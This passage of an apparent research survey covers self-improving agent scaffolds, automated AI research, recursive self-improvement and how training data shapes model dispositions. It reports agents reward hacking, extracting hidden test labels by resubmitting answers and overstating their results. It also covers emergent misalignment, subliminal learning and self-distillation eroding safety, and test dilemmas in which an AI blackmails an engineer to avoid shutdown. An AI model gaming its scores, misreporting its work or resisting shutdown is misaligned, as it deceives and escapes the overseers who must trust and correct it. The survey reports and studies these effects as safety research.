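Srikanth and colleagues then had an improved agent do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built one. Over three runs each, the improved agent's scaffolds reached an average of 0.780 and the human-built agent's 0.782. The improved agent may have reached its scores faster, but three runs are too few to tell. The system had improved at research tasks, but there was no clear sign that it had become better at improving itself.

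A fixed test can also cap improvement, because an agent can't learn from differences that the test doesn't measure. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes a system in which the evaluator improves along with the agent. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on trusted examples. A panel of AI judges accepted the system's scientific papers about 1.8 times as often as papers by earlier self-improving agents, though this is weak evidence of whether human scientists would accept them.

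### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Hexo Labs, in which one model studies an agent's record and then either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning on the agent's weights. In the three reported tasks, the model worked on the scaffold until progress stalled and then turned to the weights.

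| Task | Start | Best with scaffold changes | Best after weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-chip program (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-expression data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The legal result is the least reliable, because the model was trained on attempts run against the test cases. The speed result is more convincing, since a program that runs 12 times faster is useful even if the model learned nothing general. Hebbar and colleagues argue that the weight updates added knowledge no scaffold could supply, but their evidence from the gene-expression task is weak. The trained model's key discovery was rounding the results to non-negative whole numbers, which one sentence in a prompt could have suggested. They also report no run with weight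 changes alone, so the benefit of alternating is uncertain.

HarnessX combined scaffold search with training by reusing the attempts from its search as training data for Qwen3.5-9B, so it needed no extra attempts. This applies the search-to-training loop to an agent. Compared with scaffold changes alone, it raised the best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, an average gain of 4.7 points. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to edit its own scaffold as well as solve the tasks. The model performed about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification, without a frontier model to propose the edits.

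Hebbar and colleagues warn that when the scaffold and the weights are both optimized against one grader, each can adapt to the quirks of the other's current version. The pair may then score well together but fail when either one changes.

### Overfitting to a benchmark

According to *RRSI* (2026), a search for better scaffolds can overfit by writing a benchmark's patterns into the scaffold, keeping edits that scored well by chance, or adding complexity that helps only on the practice tasks. If a system tries 20 useless edits and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, chance alone will make the best edit appear to add about 5.6 points on average.

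In the best-controlled test, Wang and colleagues improved scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. When each method was given five attempts per task, changing the scaffold between attempts solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, while reusing the original scaffold solved 82.0%. Much of the gain that earlier studies credited to better scaffolds may therefore have come from trying each task several times.

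Weco's results are harder to explain that way. Every version of its agent had the same dollar budget per task, and the final one matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. One of these involved weather forecasting, which the practice tasks did not cover. Part of the improvement came from shorter prompts, which let the agent take more steps within the budget. The original agent reread its whole history at every step, whereas the final one read a summary, which cut the typical prompt by a factor of 7 to 50, depending on the benchmark. The agent's rate of reward hacking on a separate set of programming tasks also fell from 55% to 32%.

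The difference probably comes from how the searches worked. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds on one benchmark, with one attempt per task. Weco tried 99 rewrites on several kinds of task, repeated the tests, and chose among the rewrites using scores the agent couldn't see. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes a similar approach, drawing each batch of practice tasks from five benchmarks so that an edit has to work on all of them.

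A scaffold that works on only one task can still be valuable if that task is long enough. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their scaffolds while playing the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules they had to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own tools, including one for comparing successive screens, and scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could revise its play but not its scaffold. An automated researcher that spends weeks on one problem could benefit in the same way.

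### Transfer between models

A scaffold that exploits one model's quirks should do little for another model. Several groups tested for this by running a scaffold developed with one model, unchanged, with a different one. *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *SelfSearch* (2026) used recent models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used older ones.

| System | Developed with | Run with | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
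|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| *SelfSearch* | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3% and 85.0% |
| *SelfSearch* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 79.2% and 76.7% |

SelfSearch produced two scaffolds in each case. The improvement carried over to other models every time, so these scaffolds are more than fixes for one model. Meta-Harness had a similar result in mathematics, where a scaffold that looks up solved problems raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models. One of the five was used to select the scaffold, but the other four gained slightly more, about 5.1 points on average. An ordinary lookup method provided most of that benefit, however,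 and Meta-Harness beat it by only 1.3 points.

Scaffold improvements can transfer between models, which makes them cheap to reuse. A developer who replaces a model with a better one of the same architecture can often keep the old scaffold and start from a higher score. The search for one SelfSearch scaffold cost $4.03, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash the scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, tying with OpenAI's Codex for the top score among the scaffolds compared.

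### Whether better models need elaborate scaffolds

The recent gains in the table are much smaller than the earlier ones, partly because newer models already score well with simple scaffolds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The model's reasoning limits performance on the remaining tasks, and a new prompt won't fix that.

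On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 with VISTA, a scaffold for visual games that lets the agent revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. VISTA's developers report a perfect score on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0, which leaves no room for those additions to improve the score there. However, the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.0 tests may have used different settings.

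Much of a scaffold makes up for habits the model lacks, such as creating the output file early, which training can teach directly. But training cannot give a model access to a company's files, permission to run experiments, or the results of last week's work. Stronger models may also make better use of these resources. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Opus 4.8 gained 34 points from revising its own scaffold, while the lower-scoring GPT-5.6 Terra gained 17.

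## What automated researchers can achieve inside a fixed architecture

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds do only one part of the research that a restriction on architectures alone still allows. How much the restriction slows progress depends partly on how well AI systems can do the rest without people.

### Why the permitted work suits agents

Much of AI research consists of ablations, experiments that change one component and keep everything else the same. To test a new filter for web pages, a researcher trains two small models with identical settings, one on the old selection of pages and one on the new, and compares their losses. An agent can write the filter, start both runs, read the result and try again with a stricter threshold. It can also test a training environment with a trial run, which shows whether the grader works and how often the current model succeeds. Tuning the training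 recipe is faster still, since a learning rate that is far too high usually shows up in the loss within minutes.

Being able to test ideas with little time and compute matters because most ideas fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% speedup took people roughly 16 hours, and most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Agents can do this trial and error around the clock.

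AI companies report rapid gains on work of this kind. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol completed a larger task, post-training Luna from a fairly vague prompt.

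The same article reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes a larger role for people, who set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If Anthropic is right, a restriction on architectures alone would still allow the work that agents do best, while forbidding some of the work that most depends on people.

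### One system for data, architectures and algorithms

ASI-Evolve used the same research cycle for all three. In each round, it looks up notes from human papers and the results of earlier rounds, writes a new program and runs the experiment. A separate component, the analyzer, condenses the logs into a short report for later rounds. Each candidate takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours to test.

In the data task, *ASI-Evolve* developed strategies for cleaning a pretraining collection. Models trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher on average than models trained on the original, and over 18 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions. In the architecture task, the system generated 1,350 designs, 105 of which beat DeltaNet, a human-designed network with a form of attention that takes less compute than the standard one. The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. The system also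 found reinforcement-learning algorithms that beat GRPO, a standard method that scores each attempt relative to its group, by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics benchmark.

The two gains are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that research on data is four times as productive as research on architecture. The 3.96-point data gain is over uncleaned text, which ordinary human filters would also have beaten. The 0.97-point architecture gain is over a design that specialists had already refined, and it is nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement in the same field. A fair comparison would measure both against the best human work and convert them into compute-equivalent gains. The architecture figure is also the best of 1,350 candidates, so luck probably inflated it somewhat.

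One system does all three jobs, so a developer who had to stop the architecture search could move the same agents and chips to the other two jobs the next day.

### Execution-grounded search

Language models often propose research ideas that sound good and then fail. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests the ideas and gives the results back to the model. The model proposes 50 or 80 ideas per round for up to ten rounds, some new and some combining earlier successes. The system writes the code for each idea and runs it on GPUs.

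The researchers tested the automated search on two problems. The post-training task was to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance in mathematics within a fixed training time. The search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the GRPO baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the pretraining task, taken from the NanoGPT speedrun, the search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

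The post-training discovery was a simpler version of GRPO. The model removed a correction for attempts generated by slightly older weights and a limit on the size of each update, then tuned the settings. Si and colleagues found that this worked better in their setup, which doesn't show that it is better in general. They used the highest validation score reached during training to choose between ideas and to report the result, so the 69.4% is probably a little too high.

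METR (2026) classified all 77 speedrun records set by March 2026, four of which credited an AI agent alongside a person. The table shows whether an architecture-only restriction would allow those four contributions and the two discoveries from Si and colleagues.

| System | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-grounded search, post-training | Simpler update rule, tuned settings | None |
| Execution-grounded search, pretraining | Tuned settings, averaging the weights from several points in training | Several changes to the network |
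| Hiverge | Better division of work between chips | Changes to the gates on connections that skip layers |
| Locus | Faster code for computing the loss | None |
| Aster | Faster memory access | None |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter texts early in training | None |

Most of these discoveries would be allowed, but nobody has measured how much of the 16-minute saving in pretraining came from the network changes. METR judged all four agent contributions to be fairly shallow. It also found them similar to recent human entries. Four contributions are too few to show that agents' ideas are less original than people's. The people who ran the agents did not disclose how much guidance they gave or how many attempts failed.

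Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) provides a cleaner test because the rules fixed the architecture and allowed changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, using roughly 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

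On another speedrun leaderboard from Prime Intellect, the baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Agents can evidently make steady progress on a well-measured problem, but here they still trail the human record.

### Inventing a method and judging a result

Agents do worse when they must invent a substantially new method. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks them to match the gain from a recent human paper they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first test, in which the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The agents' write-ups also overstated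 their results.

This result is directly relevant to an architecture-only restriction, because the human method is a training technique that the restriction would allow. It suggests that in 2026 agents could not yet do the most inventive part of the permitted work. But the comparison was demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work. Most human teams given the same budget would presumably not have invented anything as good either.

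CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, ran a broader test in July 2026. It gave agents research questions from two unpublished human projects and had the original researchers grade the resulting papers. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes this method. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. The sample is small, but the agents had trouble with the parts of research that no automatic score measures.

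Post-training a model with known methods lies somewhere between tuning and invention. PostTrainBench tests how well agents can improve small base models. *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best agents of early 2026, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, achieved gains of 25 to 28% on this benchmark, compared with 51% for human-tuned versions. Newer models have since overtaken those two.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

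Agents have also beaten professional researchers when given a clear score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This alignment research problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

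PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They worked in separate sandboxes but shared code and findings. Assigning each agent a different broad direction helped considerably, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas. A fixed research workflow made them perform worse, because it kept them from running a quick, small experiment before committing to a full one.

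The methods changed how the strong model learned from unreliable labels. One estimated when the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels. Another trained only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations. A restriction on architecture alone would allow both methods.

The agents also found several ways to score highly without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the teacher's labels unnecessary. They extracted hidden test labels by changing their answer to one question, resubmitting and checking whether the overall score rose. Blocking some of these tricks led the agents to find new ones.

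Wen and colleagues used the chat dataset for their main result because it was harder to exploit. But the agents could make unlimited submissions, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, and the 0.97 may overstate the real improvement. The results of two methods on the mathematics and programming datasets give a better idea of what the agents had learned. One method worked on both datasets, and the other only on mathematics. When the team tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. The team suspects it hadn't drawn out the larger model's judgments well enough, so this one attempt doesn't rule out better transfer.

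Reward hacking is a problem for any automated researcher, since a better searcher is also better at finding flaws in the score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post comparing three models on a small image-training task, ranks the same model first at both the task and specification gaming. The post treats the task as a modest proxy for research on a next-generation model. Developers can address reward hacking by testing each discovery on data and models that the agents never had access to, but this costs more and slows the research cycle.

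### Acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside tests use small models and modest budgets, so they may miss what companies achieve with their best unreleased systems. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment, and over eleven weeks its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

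The estimate depends on the choice of models and methods. Alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

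Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted evidence that included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's judgment on either point.

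The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers another explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, well before agents could have done much of the research. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, so the company may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If that is right, automated researchers account for less of the speedup, but it would still have come from a kind of training that an architecture-only restriction would allow.

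The second METR analysis, by Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, used 13 models to estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. AI-assisted research is one possible cause, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a backlog of human work is a simpler explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare compute.

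Broader measures of capability don't show a matching break. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a better base model might need further training before its advantage appeared in tests of long reasoning.

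Neither analysis isolates the gains made inside a fixed architecture. Anthropic's index combines the effects of data, training, architecture and compute, and a new network design could explain part of the fall in OpenAI's loss. To show how much automated researchers can achieve under this restriction, a company would have to publish results from a period when it kept one architecture and let agents improve everything else.

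### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Automated research creates a feedback loop, because better AI systems can do more research, which produces better systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, because research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out.

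A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Assume that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research it can do, for example because twice as many copies can run on the same chips.

If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so the next one takes about 79% as long (1.59 ÷ 2). If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which it compares to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

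An architecture freeze would lower r by removing one source of gains. If half of Patel and Han's recipe gain came from architecture, as assumed earlier, architecture changes contributed about 17% of progress on the log scale. If nothing replaced those gains, r would fall from 1.5 to about 1.25.

Holding compute fixed also weakens the loop, because researchers need both ideas and chips for experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to L^0.7 × C^0.3, where L is AI labour and C is experiment compute. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Progress then accelerates only if 0.7 × r exceeds 1.

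| Case | Feedback number | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| All research allowed, compute grows with AI labour | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| Architecture frozen, compute grows with AI labour | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| All research allowed, compute fixed | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Architecture frozen, compute fixed | 0.87 | 1.07 |

With these numbers, it takes both measures to stop the acceleration. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If architecture supplied more than a third of future progress, freezing it would be enough to bring 1.5 below 1. If it supplied 72%, the share Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer, freezing it would bring 1.5 down to 0.42, so another discovery of that size would matter a great deal. But agents that could no longer work on architecture would move to other research and recover some of the loss.

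The weight on compute matters just as much. Cotra uses a model that weights labour and experiment compute equally. Under that model, doubling the pace of AI progress would have required perhaps ten times as much research labour, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. With equal weights, fixed compute alone would cut the feedback number from 1.5 to 0.75. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, which is simply assumed in this simple formula.

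Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list other possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026), including data and the compute needed to run models. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Research can advance quickly even when the feedback number is below 1 and it does not amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes this point and adds that amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Anthropic's doubled pace is therefore compatible with a number on either side of 1. A restriction on architecture alone would leave developers free to buy more chips, so it corresponds to the second row of the table, where progress still accelerates, rather than the fourth.

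## How training data changes a model's dispositions

Automated researchers usually choose training data for its effect on capability, but the data can also change how a model tends to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

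This is possible because examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. An assistant that asks before deleting files might care about the user's wishes or might avoid irreversible actions. These motives would lead to different behaviour when a user explicitly orders a deletion. The earlier documents apparently influence which motive the model learns.

### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on a narrow set of programs with security flaws made them misaligned on many unrelated prompts, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes this result.

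One possible explanation is that training favours any change to the weights that makes the examples more likely. A model could learn only to write flawed code, or it could learn to disregard its users' interests in general. Both changes fit the examples, but the second would also affect medical advice and conversations about politics.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model a narrow behavior without making it broadly misaligned. They trained on one narrow dataset with several learning schedules, but no run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts overlapped moderately to strongly, which is consistent with fine-tuning having made one general change.

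The misalignment was uneven, however. The original models' activations while reading an evaluation question helped predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. The same flawed data could therefore harm two base models with the same architecture differently. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish what causes the general misalignment.

Insecure code could easily get into a training set by accident. An automated pipeline that keeps every program that passes its tests will keep some with security holes, because ordinary tests check only the output. But Betley and colleagues used a dataset devoted to insecure code, so their result doesn't show that a small share of it in a large mixture would have the same effect.

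### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from training data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. This differs from training on insecure code, where an inspector who knew what to look for could find the flaws. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which a prompt tells the teacher model to be obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

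Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a Gemma model with 4 billion.

A toy example shows how numbers could carry a preference. A teacher network and a student network each have two weights, a and b, which all start at 0. Each network's answer to a number question is a + 2b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises its a to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1.

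The student then trains only on that number answer. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so b moves twice as far as a. The student ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. It now gives the teacher's number answer and has acquired a fifth of the teacher's liking for cats.

Now suppose the student uses the same formula but starts with a = 0 and b = 1. Training has to lower its number answer from 2 to 1, which changes the weights to a = −0.2 and b = 0.6. The student now slightly dislikes cats, so the trait did not transfer even though the student and teacher have the same architecture. In the toy network, training always moves the student toward the teacher if both start from the same weights. If they start from different weights, training can move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

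The toy example is only an analogy, because real networks are far more complicated and a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. But the distinction it illustrates matters in practice. Two models have the same starting weights if a developer fine-tunes both from one base model, but share only an architecture if the developer pretrains each from different random weights.

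Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, the low-rank adapters that developers often train in place of the full set of weights. If that is right, developers who update all the weights may avoid the effect. But the paper concentrates on open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover the GPT results.

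The toy network suggests that training models on one another's outputs is risky when they share a starting point, so a regulator who approves a base model may be wrong to expect its descendants to be safe. Removing objectionable text from the training data would not help if the trait is passed on through sequences of numbers. Pretraining a new network from different random weights would remove the shared starting point and comply with an architecture-only restriction, but it would cost as much as any other pretraining run. The new model could also still learn whatever the old model's text stated openly.

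Testing the teacher is a more direct safeguard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait, so a thorough enough test should reveal the trait before it passes to a student.

### Small tendencies over many generations

A tendency too weak for tests to detect could still become serious if it grows each time a model prepares data for its successor. Pope, summarizing work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes how this might happen when models filter training data. Suppose a model is slightly biased against a demographic group, and its developer has it remove factually implausible texts. The model wrongly removes more of the favourable texts about the group than the hostile ones. The next model learns from a more hostile collection and filters it even less fairly.

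Rewriting could cause a similar loop. If each model rewrites its training text in the few styles it favours, the range of writing styles could shrink, which would be a form of model collapse. Over several rounds, models might also come to use words differently from people, which would make written instructions less reliable for controlling them. Outsiders could exploit the loop too, for example by prompting a chatbot to express an opinion and rating the answer highly, in the hope that the developer will train on it.

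Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the documents about a group are hostile. The first model is 12.5% more likely to keep a hostile document than a favourable one, and this bias grows in proportion to the hostile share of a model's training data. If each model filters the documents its predecessor kept, the hostile share is 11% after one round, 19% after five and 51% after ten. If each model instead filters the original collection, the share levels off at about 11.2%, because deletions do not accumulate from one model to the next.

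Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow stronger over generations of models. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), superstitious optimism and cynicism about people. Each model then produced training data for the next. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and a run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

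| Training method | Starting weights in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | The initial model's | Trait mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | The initial model's | Trait grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | The previous model's | Trait grew under a wide range of settings |
| Preference training | The initial model's | Trait mostly did not grow |

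The few cases of growth in ordinary fine-tuning were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing when it had trained on 26. None of ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds reproduced the growth. In a similar test with sycophancy, five of ten repeats did. Growth also tended to ruin the model's writing. The most optimistic model answered mostly in lucky emojis, which any developer would notice.

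Preference training is more worrying because the models stayed fairly coherent as the trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the initial model. This constantly pushes the model away from its starting point, much as users might by repeatedly preferring the more flattering of two chatbots. Restarting from the initial model mostly stopped the growth, so a developer could limit it by training each new generation from a saved early copy of the weights.

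These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. They also test Pope's mechanism only indirectly, because no model filtered or rewrote a large human dataset. Still, they are evidence against the idea that training on model output makes every small tendency keep growing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, however, that recursive self-distillation can make models less safe. In this method, a model answers a task with some extra context, such as a user's comment, and then trains to give the same answer without it. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. The two open models they tested, each with 14 billion weights, initially gave safe answers to all the harmful requests used in training, and the extra context was harmless. Over repeated rounds, the models still became much more willing to help with harmful requests they had not trained on. In the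 worst cases, compliance on one benchmark rose from about 30% to about 95%.

Scores in mathematics and instruction-following held up, so capability tests would not have revealed the change. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' initial hypothesis is that the extra context slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where safety training has much of its effect, and that repeated training amplifies the change.

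The two studies are compatible, because in both the serious growth occurred when weights carried over from round to round. But Roe and colleagues gave their models the trait deliberately, while in the self-distillation experiments unsafe behaviour developed in models that initially gave safe answers, so testing the first teacher, the safeguard against subliminal learning, would not have been enough. Most of the self-distillation experiments used a narrow set of harmful requests, which is an unusual way to train a model. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem on their own, but mixing them with the harmful requests did not prevent it, and some specially selected harmless prompts did cause it.

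The same training can also weaken some tendencies and strengthen others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to behave the same way when its prompt varies, without labelled answers. In models deliberately trained to misbehave, these methods suppressed emergent misalignment and reward hacking but strengthened other failures, especially sycophancy. A model that already flatters users however they phrase a question is consistent, so the training doesn't penalize the flattery. Africa and Mani recommend fixing such failures before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

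### Better behaviour from ethical advice and stories

Training data can improve dispositions as well as damage them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds private information it could use to blackmail an engineer. In others, the agent could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning on different data.

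| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every row describes the same network with different weights. The models in the second and third rows were both trained on examples in which the assistant did nothing wrong, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came mainly from how the assistant explained itself in those examples. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better explanations by adding instructions to the prompt when generating the examples. They removed those instructions before training.

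The advice data and the larger set of similar dilemmas both brought the rate down to about 1%, but the advice data are more impressive because the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks, while in the test the assistant has tools and must decide what to do itself. The model trained on the advice data also did best of the models compared on overall misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

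Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make the test misleading. Such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas but not in the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations unlike those it was trained on, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

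Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AI characters behave admirably, then on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They argue that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. But the researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

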